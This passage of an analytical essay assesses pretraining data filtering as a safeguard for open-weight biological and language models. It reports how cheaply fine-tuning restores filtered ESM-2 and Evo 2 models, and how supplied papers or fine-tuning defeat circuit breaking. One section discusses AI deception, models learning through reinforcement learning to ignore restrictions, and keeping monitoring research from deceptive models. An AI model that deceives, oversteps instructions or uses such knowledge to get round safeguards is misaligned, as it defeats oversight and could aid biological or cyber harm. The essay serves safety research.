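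The losses behind these averages varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in ability to fill in amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. For the family that includes influenza, the average correlation fell by only 0.018. This is probably because the unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at any other viruses, so it had more ability to lose. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, ESM-2 is a fairly weak model of viral proteins in general. The same filter could remove more ability from a stronger model. They trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are less certain than the overall effect.

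### What it costs to undo the filter

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families the filters had removed, until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the computing cost at the study's rate of $4 per hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. The first column of costs is for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover.

| Parameters | Filling in amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
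|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

At every size, recovery took less than half a percent of the tokens used in pretraining. The recovered model was also about as good as the unfiltered one as a starting point for further training. After both were trained on laboratory measurements of mutations, they scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins whose measurements neither had seen. The filtered model scored 0.063 lower after the same training. Recovery made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

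Even a large loss at release could be cheap to reverse. At 650 million parameters, filtering did the most damage on proteins from human-infecting viruses, yet the filtered model had caught up on these by the first checkpoint, for about $2 or less. The group that took longest to recover consisted mainly of viruses that infect bacteria. A developer who measured only the damage at release would have thought the filter was strongest on human-infecting viruses, where it was among the easiest to undo.

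A filter can therefore become more effective with scale and still take little compute to reverse. As in Rathi and Radford's language models, a larger filtered model starts further behind its unfiltered counterpart but improves more with each step of fine-tuning. In these experiments the wider gap outweighed the faster learning, so the compute needed to reverse the filter rose with model size. But fine-tuning only has to add what is specific to viruses, because the filtered model has already learned how proteins in general are put together.

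Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but their figures give this limited support. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of restoring the first ability rose threefold to sixfold. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation in the larger model, so most or all of that increase could come from running a bigger model. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $8,000. A steeper rise is possible, since the step from 150 million to 650 million parameters clearly required more tokens as well, but nobody has tested it.

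### Evo 2 after release

The AISI team trained its own models, so it could compare each filtered model with an exact unfiltered counterpart. Evo 2 has no such counterpart, but people actually download it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, a set of three tests on viruses that infect humans. They measure how well a model predicts the viruses' genomes, how well it ranks mutations, and how well its internal activity predicts the virulence of influenza strains in mice.

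In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned on every species in a viral genus except one, then tested on the missing species. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of H100 time, it predicted the missing species' genome as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. This worked in both genera tested. When a whole genus was left out of the fine-tuning data, 1,000 steps improved predictions for the missing genus by about 20% in one viral family, still short of the level for harmless DNA, and 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement in the other. What the model learns about one virus therefore carries over to its close relatives but much less to distant ones.

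The ability to rank mutations took longer to recover. After 2,000 steps and 28.9 hours of H100 time, about $116 at AISI's rate, the average correlation with laboratory measurements had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the result for ESM-2, whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data.

Wei and colleagues then found that much of this information was available without any fine-tuning. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted on measured examples to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, without changing the model. For mutations, the probe reached a correlation of up to 0.159, almost as high as after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. For virulence, it reached 0.46 after fitting on 37 examples, and fine-tuning the model on influenza genomes raised this by only about 5%.

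For comparison, the team ran the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. The probe on Evo 2 did 53% better than the best probe on Llama for mutations and 77% better for virulence. The team concludes that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. The comparison also allows a milder reading. These margins imply that Llama scored about 0.10 for mutations and 0.26 for virulence, so part of the signal comes from the measured examples and would probably appear with other large models too. The rest may reflect general knowledge of genomes that also applies to viruses. Filtering out viral genomes can't remove that knowledge, and developers would want to keep it.

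The same paper warns against treating its results as evidence of a present threat, because the correlations remain modest even after fine-tuning. Righetti and colleagues also judge the risk from a retrained Evo 2 to be low, since other public models already do better at some of the tasks most relevant to misuse. To test who could do the retraining, one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to repeat an earlier retraining of Evo 2. It took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The model became clearly better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses could have been due to chance. The earlier study had taken an expert several weeks, but she could use training code published after it. The experiment shows that someone without biological training can partly undo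 the filter, but not that someone without any technical training could.

### Proteins compared with text

These results look much worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where a filtered language model was still behind an unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the two attacks cost similar amounts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack on the language model cost about $50 in computing. They say that attack reversed the filter, which is an overstatement because the filtered model never fully caught up. The largest protein model needed up to 1.4 billion tokens, more than the 300 million used on the language model, although a protein token is a single amino acid and carries less information than a piece of a word.

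The recoveries differed mainly in how complete they were and what they required. An attacker who wants to restore a protein model can use the sequences that the filter removed, which are mostly public and already sorted by virus. The AISI study therefore left the cost of finding data out of its estimates. For a language model, finding data may account for most of the cost.

Fine-tuning also resembles the test more closely for a protein model than for a language model. The protein model is trained and scored on filling in amino acids, while a language model trained on virology papers has to turn what it reads into answers to exam questions. This difference probably helps explain Glarou and Jaggi's low figures for undoing medical filters. It can't fully explain the protein results, though, because ranking mutations is a different task from filling in amino acids and took less fine-tuning to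 restore.

A third reason is that viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all other proteins. In the larger ESM-2 models, filtering harmed predictions about the stability of mutated viral proteins less than predictions about how well the virus would grow or function. Stability depends heavily on rules that a model can learn from any organism's proteins. A model is less likely to infer facts about a particular laboratory method from general text.

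The AISI result is therefore good evidence about specialised biological models but weaker evidence about chat assistants. It also covers only one design of biological model. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they work, so a user could give them viral proteins without any retraining. No one knows how to convert a change in these scores into a change in the risk of an outbreak. The tests measure skill with viral sequences, and someone who wanted to cause harm would still have to make the virus.

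### Restricting the data

If recovery is easy because the missing data are public, governments could try to keep such data from becoming public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes that governments limit access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax), much as they already limit access to patients' genetic records. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controlling such data.

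In a related paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The next level covers ordinary sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the highest covers measurements of altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. Requirements would rise from logging access to screening each user in advance. At the upper levels, researchers would run their programs at a secure computing facility instead of taking the data away, and the facility could forbid them to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with public grants. Restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a major outbreak,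 because sharing data quickly then saves lives.

The paper argues that these controls would make it easier to publish models. An attacker who can't get the data needed for fine-tuning can't use it to restore what was filtered out of an open model. There is a good economic case for restricting the data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost around $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today, while the data behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also expects biological tools to keep needing large datasets, because the underlying rules of biology are not known well enough to do without them.

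The filtering experiments also offer some support. When the AISI team removed certain viral families from the training data of its 650-million-parameter model, performance fell mainly on those families, so the model couldn't make up for the missing data by learning from the data on other viruses. The Evo 2 experiments suggest that withholding data on one species would achieve little while data on its close relatives remained available, but that withholding data on a whole genus might be effective.

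The proposal's most serious limit is that it covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. Nobody can recall high-risk data once they are online, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The sequences used to restore ESM-2 and Evo 2 are already online, so the proposal would not have made either recovery more expensive. It could only stop models from gaining abilities that depend on future measurements. Withholding a prepared dataset isn't enough either. The researchers who first retrained Evo 2 had kept their collection of viral sequences private, but the coding agent in the $760 experiment assembled a similar one from public sources.

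The proposal also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, not just viral sequences, to gain the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. The AISI study gives another reason for caution, because fine-tuning its largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins alone recovered 63% of the model's original shortfall in predicting viral mutations on one collection of measurements and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, but what matters to an attacker is how capable the filtered model becomes. International coverage is another difficulty, since data published in one country are available in all of them.

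Some developers protect a biological tool by keeping the model private and describing it only in outline. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test of whether that still works, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the test, described in Muthupandiyan's *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents had to design and train replacements for selected functions of three tools, two of them public and one a private program for designing molecules. The agents had no internet access, fixed limits on time and computing, and varying amounts of information about the original tool. There was moderate evidence that some agents remembered the public tools from their training, which would make those tools easier for them to rebuild than unfamiliar ones. *ReproBAIT* still concludes that developers may need to publish less about their tools,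 because agents could use the information to get around managed access. However, the agents received the training data, so the test did not measure whether they could succeed without it. If agents become good at rebuilding tools, keeping a model private will offer little protection once its training data are public, and controlling the data will matter more.

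## Which dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones

Viral proteins are easy to filter because public databases name the organism each sequence comes from. The data behind most dangerous abilities has no such label. A filter can remove an ability only if that ability depends on material a program can recognise, and the filter does little harm only if useful abilities don't depend on the same material.

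*Deep Ignorance* tested its filter only on biology. The paper suggests that the method could apply to other subjects, but that it probably works for precise facts and not for general tendencies. Skills such as hacking fall between the two.

### Pathogen biology

Dangerous training data is easiest to distinguish from useful data when it consists of specialised facts about pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* used a word list that flagged fewer than one document in ten.

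Many of these facts are also hard to work out. One sample question from WMDP-Bio asks which mutations consistently appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air in a mammal. The answer depends on what happened in particular infected animals, so a model that has never read about those experiments has little basis for inferring it. Another sample question asks what makes an agent effective for bioterrorism. Someone who had never read about biological weapons could make a decent guess by thinking about what an attacker would want. A filter should have a more lasting effect on the first kind of knowledge than on the second, but a single score for the whole test combines the two.

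Some dangerous virology overlaps with medicine, which makes the two hard to separate cleanly. Pathogen biology is still the best candidate for filtering, because filtering it would disadvantage few people, such as gene therapy researchers, and a developer can roughly identify them.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

A classifier could probably also find most vulnerability reports and malware code, because they have a distinctive vocabulary. But much of an attacker's skill comes from other material. Breaking into a program requires reading code closely, knowing how operating systems manage memory, and working out why software goes wrong. Programmers use these skills every day, and a model learns them from the same code and manuals that make it a good programmer.

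A usable boundary may lie between finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw first, but programmers then write a patch, while attackers have to write an exploit. Attackers often have to chain several flaws together and may see no sign of progress until the whole chain works. A developer might therefore hope to weaken a model's ability to write exploits and keep its ability to find flaws. China's government made a similar distinction in draft export controls that The Indian Express described in October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, but only restrict AI tools that help people discover vulnerabilities.

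### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. It said that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks from two phases of training. These were mid-training, the late phase that *Deep Ignorance* calls annealing, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot says that it preserved general coding skills.

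Moonshot measured the effect of the restrictions with an internal test, xdev-bench-hard, which requires a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. A similar version of the model trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, still better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express. Nobody had independently verified these results when Moonshot announced them. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged the model could still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models.

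Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot released them on Hugging Face that day under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model.

An early outside ranking by Arena, which compares AI agents using data from real users' sessions, measured usefulness rather than hacking. It placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* put the model's cyber ability only a few points below that of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. But Moonshot measured the 9.5-point reduction itself, and checking it would require both the unrestricted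 version and the published one.

### What a drop from 90.5% to 81% means

K3.1 Pro failed on 19% of the problems and the unrestricted version on 9.5%, so the restrictions doubled the failure rate. But the model still solved more than four in five problems, and an attacker can often try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it within n attempts is

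```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

For K3.1 Pro, this gives 96% after two attempts and more than 99% after three. The unrestricted version would also benefit from retrying, but has less room to improve. Success is also usually easy to check, because an exploit either works or doesn't.

The formula probably overestimates the benefit, because some problems are much harder than others. If the 19% were all problems that K3.1 Pro could never solve, retrying would not help. Giving both versions several attempts at every problem would show how much of the gap remains.

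The restrictions could matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and a single failure ends it because the defenders notice. A model that succeeds at each step 90.5% of the time would complete the attack 37% of the time. At 81% per step, it would complete the attack 12% of the time. The same restriction might therefore barely hinder someone testing exploits on their own computer, while making an attack on a well-defended network much less likely to succeed.

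K3.1 Pro is also a limited test of filtering. Maier says it was built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in later training, and IT之家 also reports that Moonshot applied large-scale reinforcement learning to K3. Moonshot withheld further hacking texts and exercises, but K3 had already learned a good deal about hacking, and whatever it learned in pretraining is presumably still in the weights. Removing the same material from pretraining might reduce hacking ability more, but could also do more damage to ordinary programming.

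The company has its own reason to keep some of the ability. It argues that open-weight models can improve security by helping organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. A model must be good at finding flaws to do that.

### Programming ability without hacking ability

Moonshot's comparison with the unrestricted version shows a loss of hacking ability. Showing that ordinary programming didn't suffer would also require both versions' scores on ordinary programming tests. Comparisons with other companies' models give some indirect evidence. The scores below come from the benchmark table that IT之家 published with its report on the release.

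| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general command-line tasks) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 | – | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 | – | 15.0 |
| xdev-bench-hard (Moonshot's internal test) | 81.0 | – | – | 85.7 | 57.1 |

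K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both programming tests, but much lower on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench, but nearly 29 points apart on Moonshot's hacking test. Exploitation therefore seems to require something beyond general programming ability, perhaps practice. However, DeepSeek's model also led GLM-5.3 by ten points on DeepSWE, so programming ability could explain part of their gap in hacking.

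Moonshot's restrictions can't fully explain K3.1 Pro's weakness, because K3 already had it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered the earlier model, which Moonshot released in July. K3 was well behind the leading American models on cyber exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this, and reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If the accusation is true, the pattern makes sense, because a closed model that refuses hacking requests provides few examples of hacking for another model to learn from. Distillation would then have produced a model that was good at programming but limited at hacking before Moonshot tried to make one.

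These comparisons suggest that a developer can partly separate hacking from programming, but the separation may not last as models improve. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor at hacking, even though the company had removed cyber material from its later training. Removing this material reduced the improvement but did not prevent it. Keeping the new model from being any better at hacking than the last would have required a much stronger measure.

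An outsider might also give the model the practice that Moonshot withheld. The model's size is one obstacle to retraining it for an individual at home, but much less of one for a company or a government. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too large for a single consumer graphics card.

### General reasoning

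General reasoning can't be removed by filtering out particular topics, because models learn it from mathematical proofs, legal judgments, discussions of broken code and many other kinds of text. A developer who removed all of these would be left with a model hardly worth releasing. Reasoning can also make other filters less effective, because a model that lacks a dangerous fact may be able to work it out.

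Imagine an expert chemist who has never read about explosives. She knows how chemical bonds store energy, why some reactions speed themselves up and what happens when a gas heats suddenly. A visitor asks her for a small device that releases a lot of energy at once, and never uses the word "bomb". She would probably understand what sort of substance could do this and might think of some candidates. The argument from this example, which one could call the reconstruction argument, has three steps:

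1. Dangerous knowledge follows from general principles and observations that people can make for themselves.
2. A sufficiently good reasoner who knows the principles can therefore work it out.
3. Developers keep the principles in the training data because chemists, doctors and programmers need them.

If all three are true, filtering makes the model reason more but does not remove the danger. Removing it completely would require removing the general knowledge or weakening the reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

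The argument is weakest where knowledge depends on observation. The chemist couldn't tell from theory alone which of her candidates would be stable enough to handle. She would have to run slow, dangerous experiments. Similarly, general biology may suggest many plausible H5N1 mutations without showing which ones occurred. A chatbot can propose a laboratory experiment, but someone else has to carry it out and report the result.

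In cybersecurity, the model can carry out the experiments itself, often in seconds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave OpenAI models access to a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attack. The models received a goal but no login details and no instructions for reaching it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

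The test has several limitations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models' training data also presumably included a great deal about computer security, so the result doesn't show that a model without that knowledge could have done the same. But it does show that removing descriptions of known attacks would not be enough against a model that can invent new ones. Since the older model failed every time, a developer who tested a filter only on models of that generation could have wrongly concluded that later models wouldn't work out the techniques the filter had removed.

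### Have filtered models filled the gaps?

The best reply to the reconstruction argument is that filtered models have shown real gaps. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on plenty of general science but didn't recover most of what the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models and AISI's protein models both fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew. If larger models could easily infer what a filter had removed, the gap should shrink with size.

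But none of these experiments gave a strong reasoner much opportunity to reason. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and only answered test questions. Rathi and Radford's models were even smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, although it uses only 104 billion at a time. A protein model that fills in missing amino acids isn't reasoning about virology in any ordinary sense. The gaps are real, but these experiments couldn't have shown whether a model that thinks about a problem for hours and checks its own work could reconstruct the missing knowledge.

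Researchers could run a better test by removing a harmless subject from the training data of several models, including one large enough to reason well, and then giving each model varying amounts of time to think. They would separately score questions whose answers follow from the remaining text and questions whose answers depend on particular observations. If scores on the first group rose with thinking time and scores on the second stayed near chance, filtering would still be worthwhile for subjects such as virology, where many important facts come from experiments. If both rose, the case for filtering would be much weaker.

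Until somebody does this, the reconstruction argument seems strong for hacking and uncertain for biology. In both subjects, the developer has to consider how the model might improve after release. A published model doesn't become better at reasoning by itself, so the developer can at least test the version it plans to publish. But users can give the model better tools, more computing time or human guidance. AISI noted that all three might have improved the results in its hacking test.

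### Deception and overstepping instructions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users or taking actions that nobody authorised. Filtering training data by topic is a poor way to remove dispositions. Deception appears in novels, court records, histories of wartime spying and articles that teach people to recognise fraud. A model trained without any of this material would understand lying poorly, so it would be easy to fool and of little use against scams.

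Overstepping instructions is even harder to find in the data, because a model could learn it through reinforcement learning without reading a description of it. If training rewards a model for finishing a task, and ignoring a restriction sometimes makes the task easier, it may also strengthen the model's tendency to ignore restrictions. In that case the developer would have to change the tasks or the rewards, because there would be no document to remove.

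*Deep Ignorance* provides the closest experimental evidence on deception. It examined a toxicity-filtered model and found that it was almost as easy to retrain to comply with harmful requests as an ordinary model. This evidence is only indirect, because complying with harmful requests is different from deceiving.

Filtering could still remove knowledge that makes a bad disposition more dangerous. For example, research papers on how developers monitor AI systems and test them for dishonesty can be identified by their subject. A deceptive model that had never read them might be easier to catch, though no more honest. A more ambitious filter would remove stories about AI systems that lie or escape, in case models learn to expect such behaviour of themselves. That would also remove text that could help a model understand why people object to the behaviour, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

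Retraining also poses a different problem for dispositions. Anyone who wants a dishonest model can fine-tune one, probably without much more effort than it takes to remove refusals, which the Financial Times reporters did in less than ten minutes. Most users don't want to do that. They need the model to be honest when they download it and to stay honest after they adapt it to their own work. Whether it does depends mainly on how the developer trained and tested its behaviour, and little on topic filtering.

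## Supplying the missing knowledge while the model is in use

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. It can't stop a user from putting a scientific paper into the prompt or letting the model search for one. Researchers call such material in-context information. The user needs only a document that contains the missing facts, not a training run or a large collection of papers.

A model can often use such a document even if it has never read anything else on the subject. It learned from all of its training text how to follow an argument, compare two results and apply a rule, and a filter that drops a tenth of the documents leaves most of that text in place. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar division inside trained models. They ranked components of the weights by curvature, which measures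 how sharply a model's error rises when the weights change slightly. Curvature is much higher for text the model has memorised than for other text. When they used this ranking to edit out memorised material, the models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but could still find facts in a passage and reason logically. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because they edited trained models rather than filtering training data.

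Other ways of removing knowledge probably have the same weakness. Shilov and colleagues confined knowledge of a subject to specific weights, which the developer later deletes. They expect their models to behave like models trained on filtered data when a user supplies the missing information.

### The open-book test

*Deep Ignorance* tested this directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from papers that the study's filter was meant to exclude. The questions were intended to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract at hand. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

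According to EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when it wasn't given the abstract, and almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was. EleutherAI published these scores as a chart, without exact figures. It suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the abstract and background knowledge.

The test was easier than real use because the model always received the right passage with nothing misleading beside it, while someone using a search tool has to find the right paper and recognise it. But the test also left out much of what makes current models useful. The team had trained its models on stretches of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages, so it could not test whether a filtered model can read fifty papers and combine them into a plan.

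### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the forbidden subject, so it affects passages in the prompt as well as knowledge stored in the weights. The team applied it at six of the model's 32 layers, pushing the activity in a direction unrelated to the original one so that later layers couldn't use it.

The filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to answer the questions correctly even when given the abstract. They also did worse without it. The table gives some of the closed-book scores from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page accompanying the downloadable models. WMDP-Bio here means the robust questions, on which guessing gets 25%, and HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations.

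| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Circuit breaking only | 29.5% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Strong filter only | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 39.5% | 48.0% |
| The same, with latent adversarial training | 27.8% | 42.1% | 56.2% |

Strong filtering and circuit breaking together reduced the score to the level of random guessing, but also lowered the HellaSwag score by almost eight points. Adding latent adversarial training avoided that loss but slightly weakened the suppression. The combined defences also worked better than filtering alone when the team put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt or manipulated the model's internal activity.

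The team then fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts. None of the defences withstood this, because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstracts supply the knowledge that the filter removed.

The attack may also need very little dangerous data, since fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking when it was the only defence. If that also works on models with both defences, an attacker would need no virology papers for fine-tuning, only the one that answers the question at hand. The attacker would then largely avoid having to assemble a large collection of dangerous papers, which the team had hoped would be the obstacle.

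### Whether an informed user gains anything

In 2025 the team had a reply, which it put in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. If a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs:

1. A filtered model can help with the removed subject only if someone supplies the documents.
2. Anyone who can supply the documents can also read and understand them.
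3. Anyone who understands the documents can do most of what the model would do with them.

Therefore the model gives that person little extra help.

The first premise is roughly right, unless the model can work out the missing facts by reasoning. But the "someone" could be the model itself. An agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, can search, read the results and search again. Its user may never see the documents or know which ones to ask for. The second premise also equates having a paper with understanding it, and these are very different in a technical field.

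Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, no longer accepts the third premise. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the footnote had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He gives his own work as a counterexample, because he knows how to program yet gains enormously from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. A chatbot mostly answers questions, so it is less useful to someone who already knows the answers. An agent can also plan the work, carry it out and find out why a step failed, all of which experts want help with.

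O'Brien also thinks that the paper presented filtering too favourably, and now says it should have stressed that filtering isn't enough when attackers have the weights. The University of Oxford's announcement was even more favourable, quoting his co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the open-book result in the same paper showed how easily a user could supply the missing knowledge.

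O'Brien's example refutes the general claim that informed people gain little from a model. But Claude knows a great deal about programming, so the example doesn't show how much a virologist would gain from a model that knows no virology. Programming also suits agents unusually well, since they can run and correct a program within minutes.

Some independent evidence comes from the AI engineer who used a coding agent to retrain the genome model Evo 2 in a weekend. She worked from published research and code, so her success suggests that an agent can help a lot even when the sources are public. But nobody tested how she would do on the same task without the agent, and all the work was done on a computer.

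Getting information out of a model is only "one small step" on the long pathway to a biological attack, according to Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. Guerra adds that it is very hard to test how much a model would help across the whole pathway, so researchers test parts of it instead. Her point supports both sides of the dispute, because a model given the right paper still can't do the laboratory work, but it could also help with steps other than finding information, such as planning and troubleshooting. A filter aimed at facts may leave much of that help in place.

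### A novice and a specialist

Suppose two people download the same filtered model and have the same forty virology papers. One is a novice with a general science education who has never worked in a laboratory, and the other is a specialist with ten years of laboratory experience.

The filtered model can help the novice make sense of the papers by defining terms, summarising results and putting the papers in a sensible order. However, scientists write papers for colleagues and leave out what every colleague knows, and the filtered model lacks much of that background too. It may miss that two results conflict because the laboratories used different methods, or that a later technique has replaced the one it recommends, and the novice won't catch the mistake. An unfiltered model would be more likely to catch it. The filter therefore still hinders the novice, who would also have to learn the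 practical work.

The specialist doesn't need the papers explained, but an agent could save them a lot of time by searching the literature, writing software to analyse results, checking calculations and suggesting why an experiment failed. When the filtered model makes a mistake because it lacks background knowledge, the specialist can notice and correct it with a sentence in the prompt. For this user, the filtered model may be almost as useful as an unfiltered one.

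The 2025 reply therefore fails for both the novice, who can't use the documents alone, and the specialist, who can but still benefits from the model's labour. The filter protects less against the specialist, who is better placed to do harm. That matters less if a developer mainly wants to stop people with little expertise, because the filter still has some value after they find the documents. In 2025, Google warned that its models might soon reach a critical level of "harmful novice uplift", and Anthropic was concerned about help for people with basic science backgrounds.

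This value will probably shrink as agents improve, because a better agent could notice what background knowledge it lacks and look it up, as a good scientist does when moving to a new field. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to work only for a time. In hacking, the gap between novice and specialist may close sooner, because the agent can test what it has read on a computer and see from the response whether it misunderstood.

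Casper and colleagues want researchers to compare models that have the relevant knowledge with models that lack it, giving both search tools and complex, realistic tasks. A trial could also include novices and specialists, who would all receive the same documents on a harmless subject and work either alone, with a filtered model, or with an unfiltered one. If people with the filtered model did no better than people working alone, the footnote would be right. The difference in results between people using the filtered and unfiltered models would show how much help the filter prevents.

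### Models that can't use what they read

O'Brien's proposed solution is a model that doesn't know the dangerous subject and can't reason about it when somebody supplies the facts. In its article, EleutherAI also calls for safeguards that prevent both the knowledge and the reasoning, and that survive tampering.

Preventing a model from using supplied facts is not difficult in itself, and many unlearning methods do it by accident. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that models treated with leading methods often couldn't use the removed information even when the prompt stated the correct answer. The researchers regarded this as a defect and modified several of the methods so that a model would forget a fact but still use it when a user supplied it. The modified methods removed knowledge about as well as the originals. This is sensible for a company that has erased a customer's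 details from its model but still wants the model to read the customer's letters. However, it removes a useful protection from an open model that is not supposed to help with dangerous virology.

Preventing a model from using supplied papers also burdens legitimate users more than filtering its training data does. A vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the relevant papers to fill in what it doesn't know. If the model can't reason about those papers either, the researcher has to use a different model. *Deep Ignorance* even describes the ability to use supplied facts as an advantage for hosted models, because a provider could filter the model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. With an open model, nobody can limit the database to trusted users.

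The block would also be hard to confine to dangerous uses. The same passage about how a virus spreads between mammals could help someone plan an attack or investigate an outbreak. Open-book questions on harmless virology and medicine would measure the harm to legitimate work better than the general tests in the table.

Tampering is probably the greater obstacle. A model that can read about everything except virology still has the general ability to read and reason, so an attacker only has to remove whatever stops it from using that ability on virology. Such a defense again suppresses an ability without removing it, which may be why circuit breaking failed so quickly.

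Research in 2026 has made little visible progress on this problem. Casper and colleagues wrote in their March review that tamper-resistant safeguards against search tools "remain unaddressed". The unlearning method *RepSelect* withstood a few worked examples in the prompt, but such examples mainly show a model how to answer, while a scientific paper can contain the answer itself.

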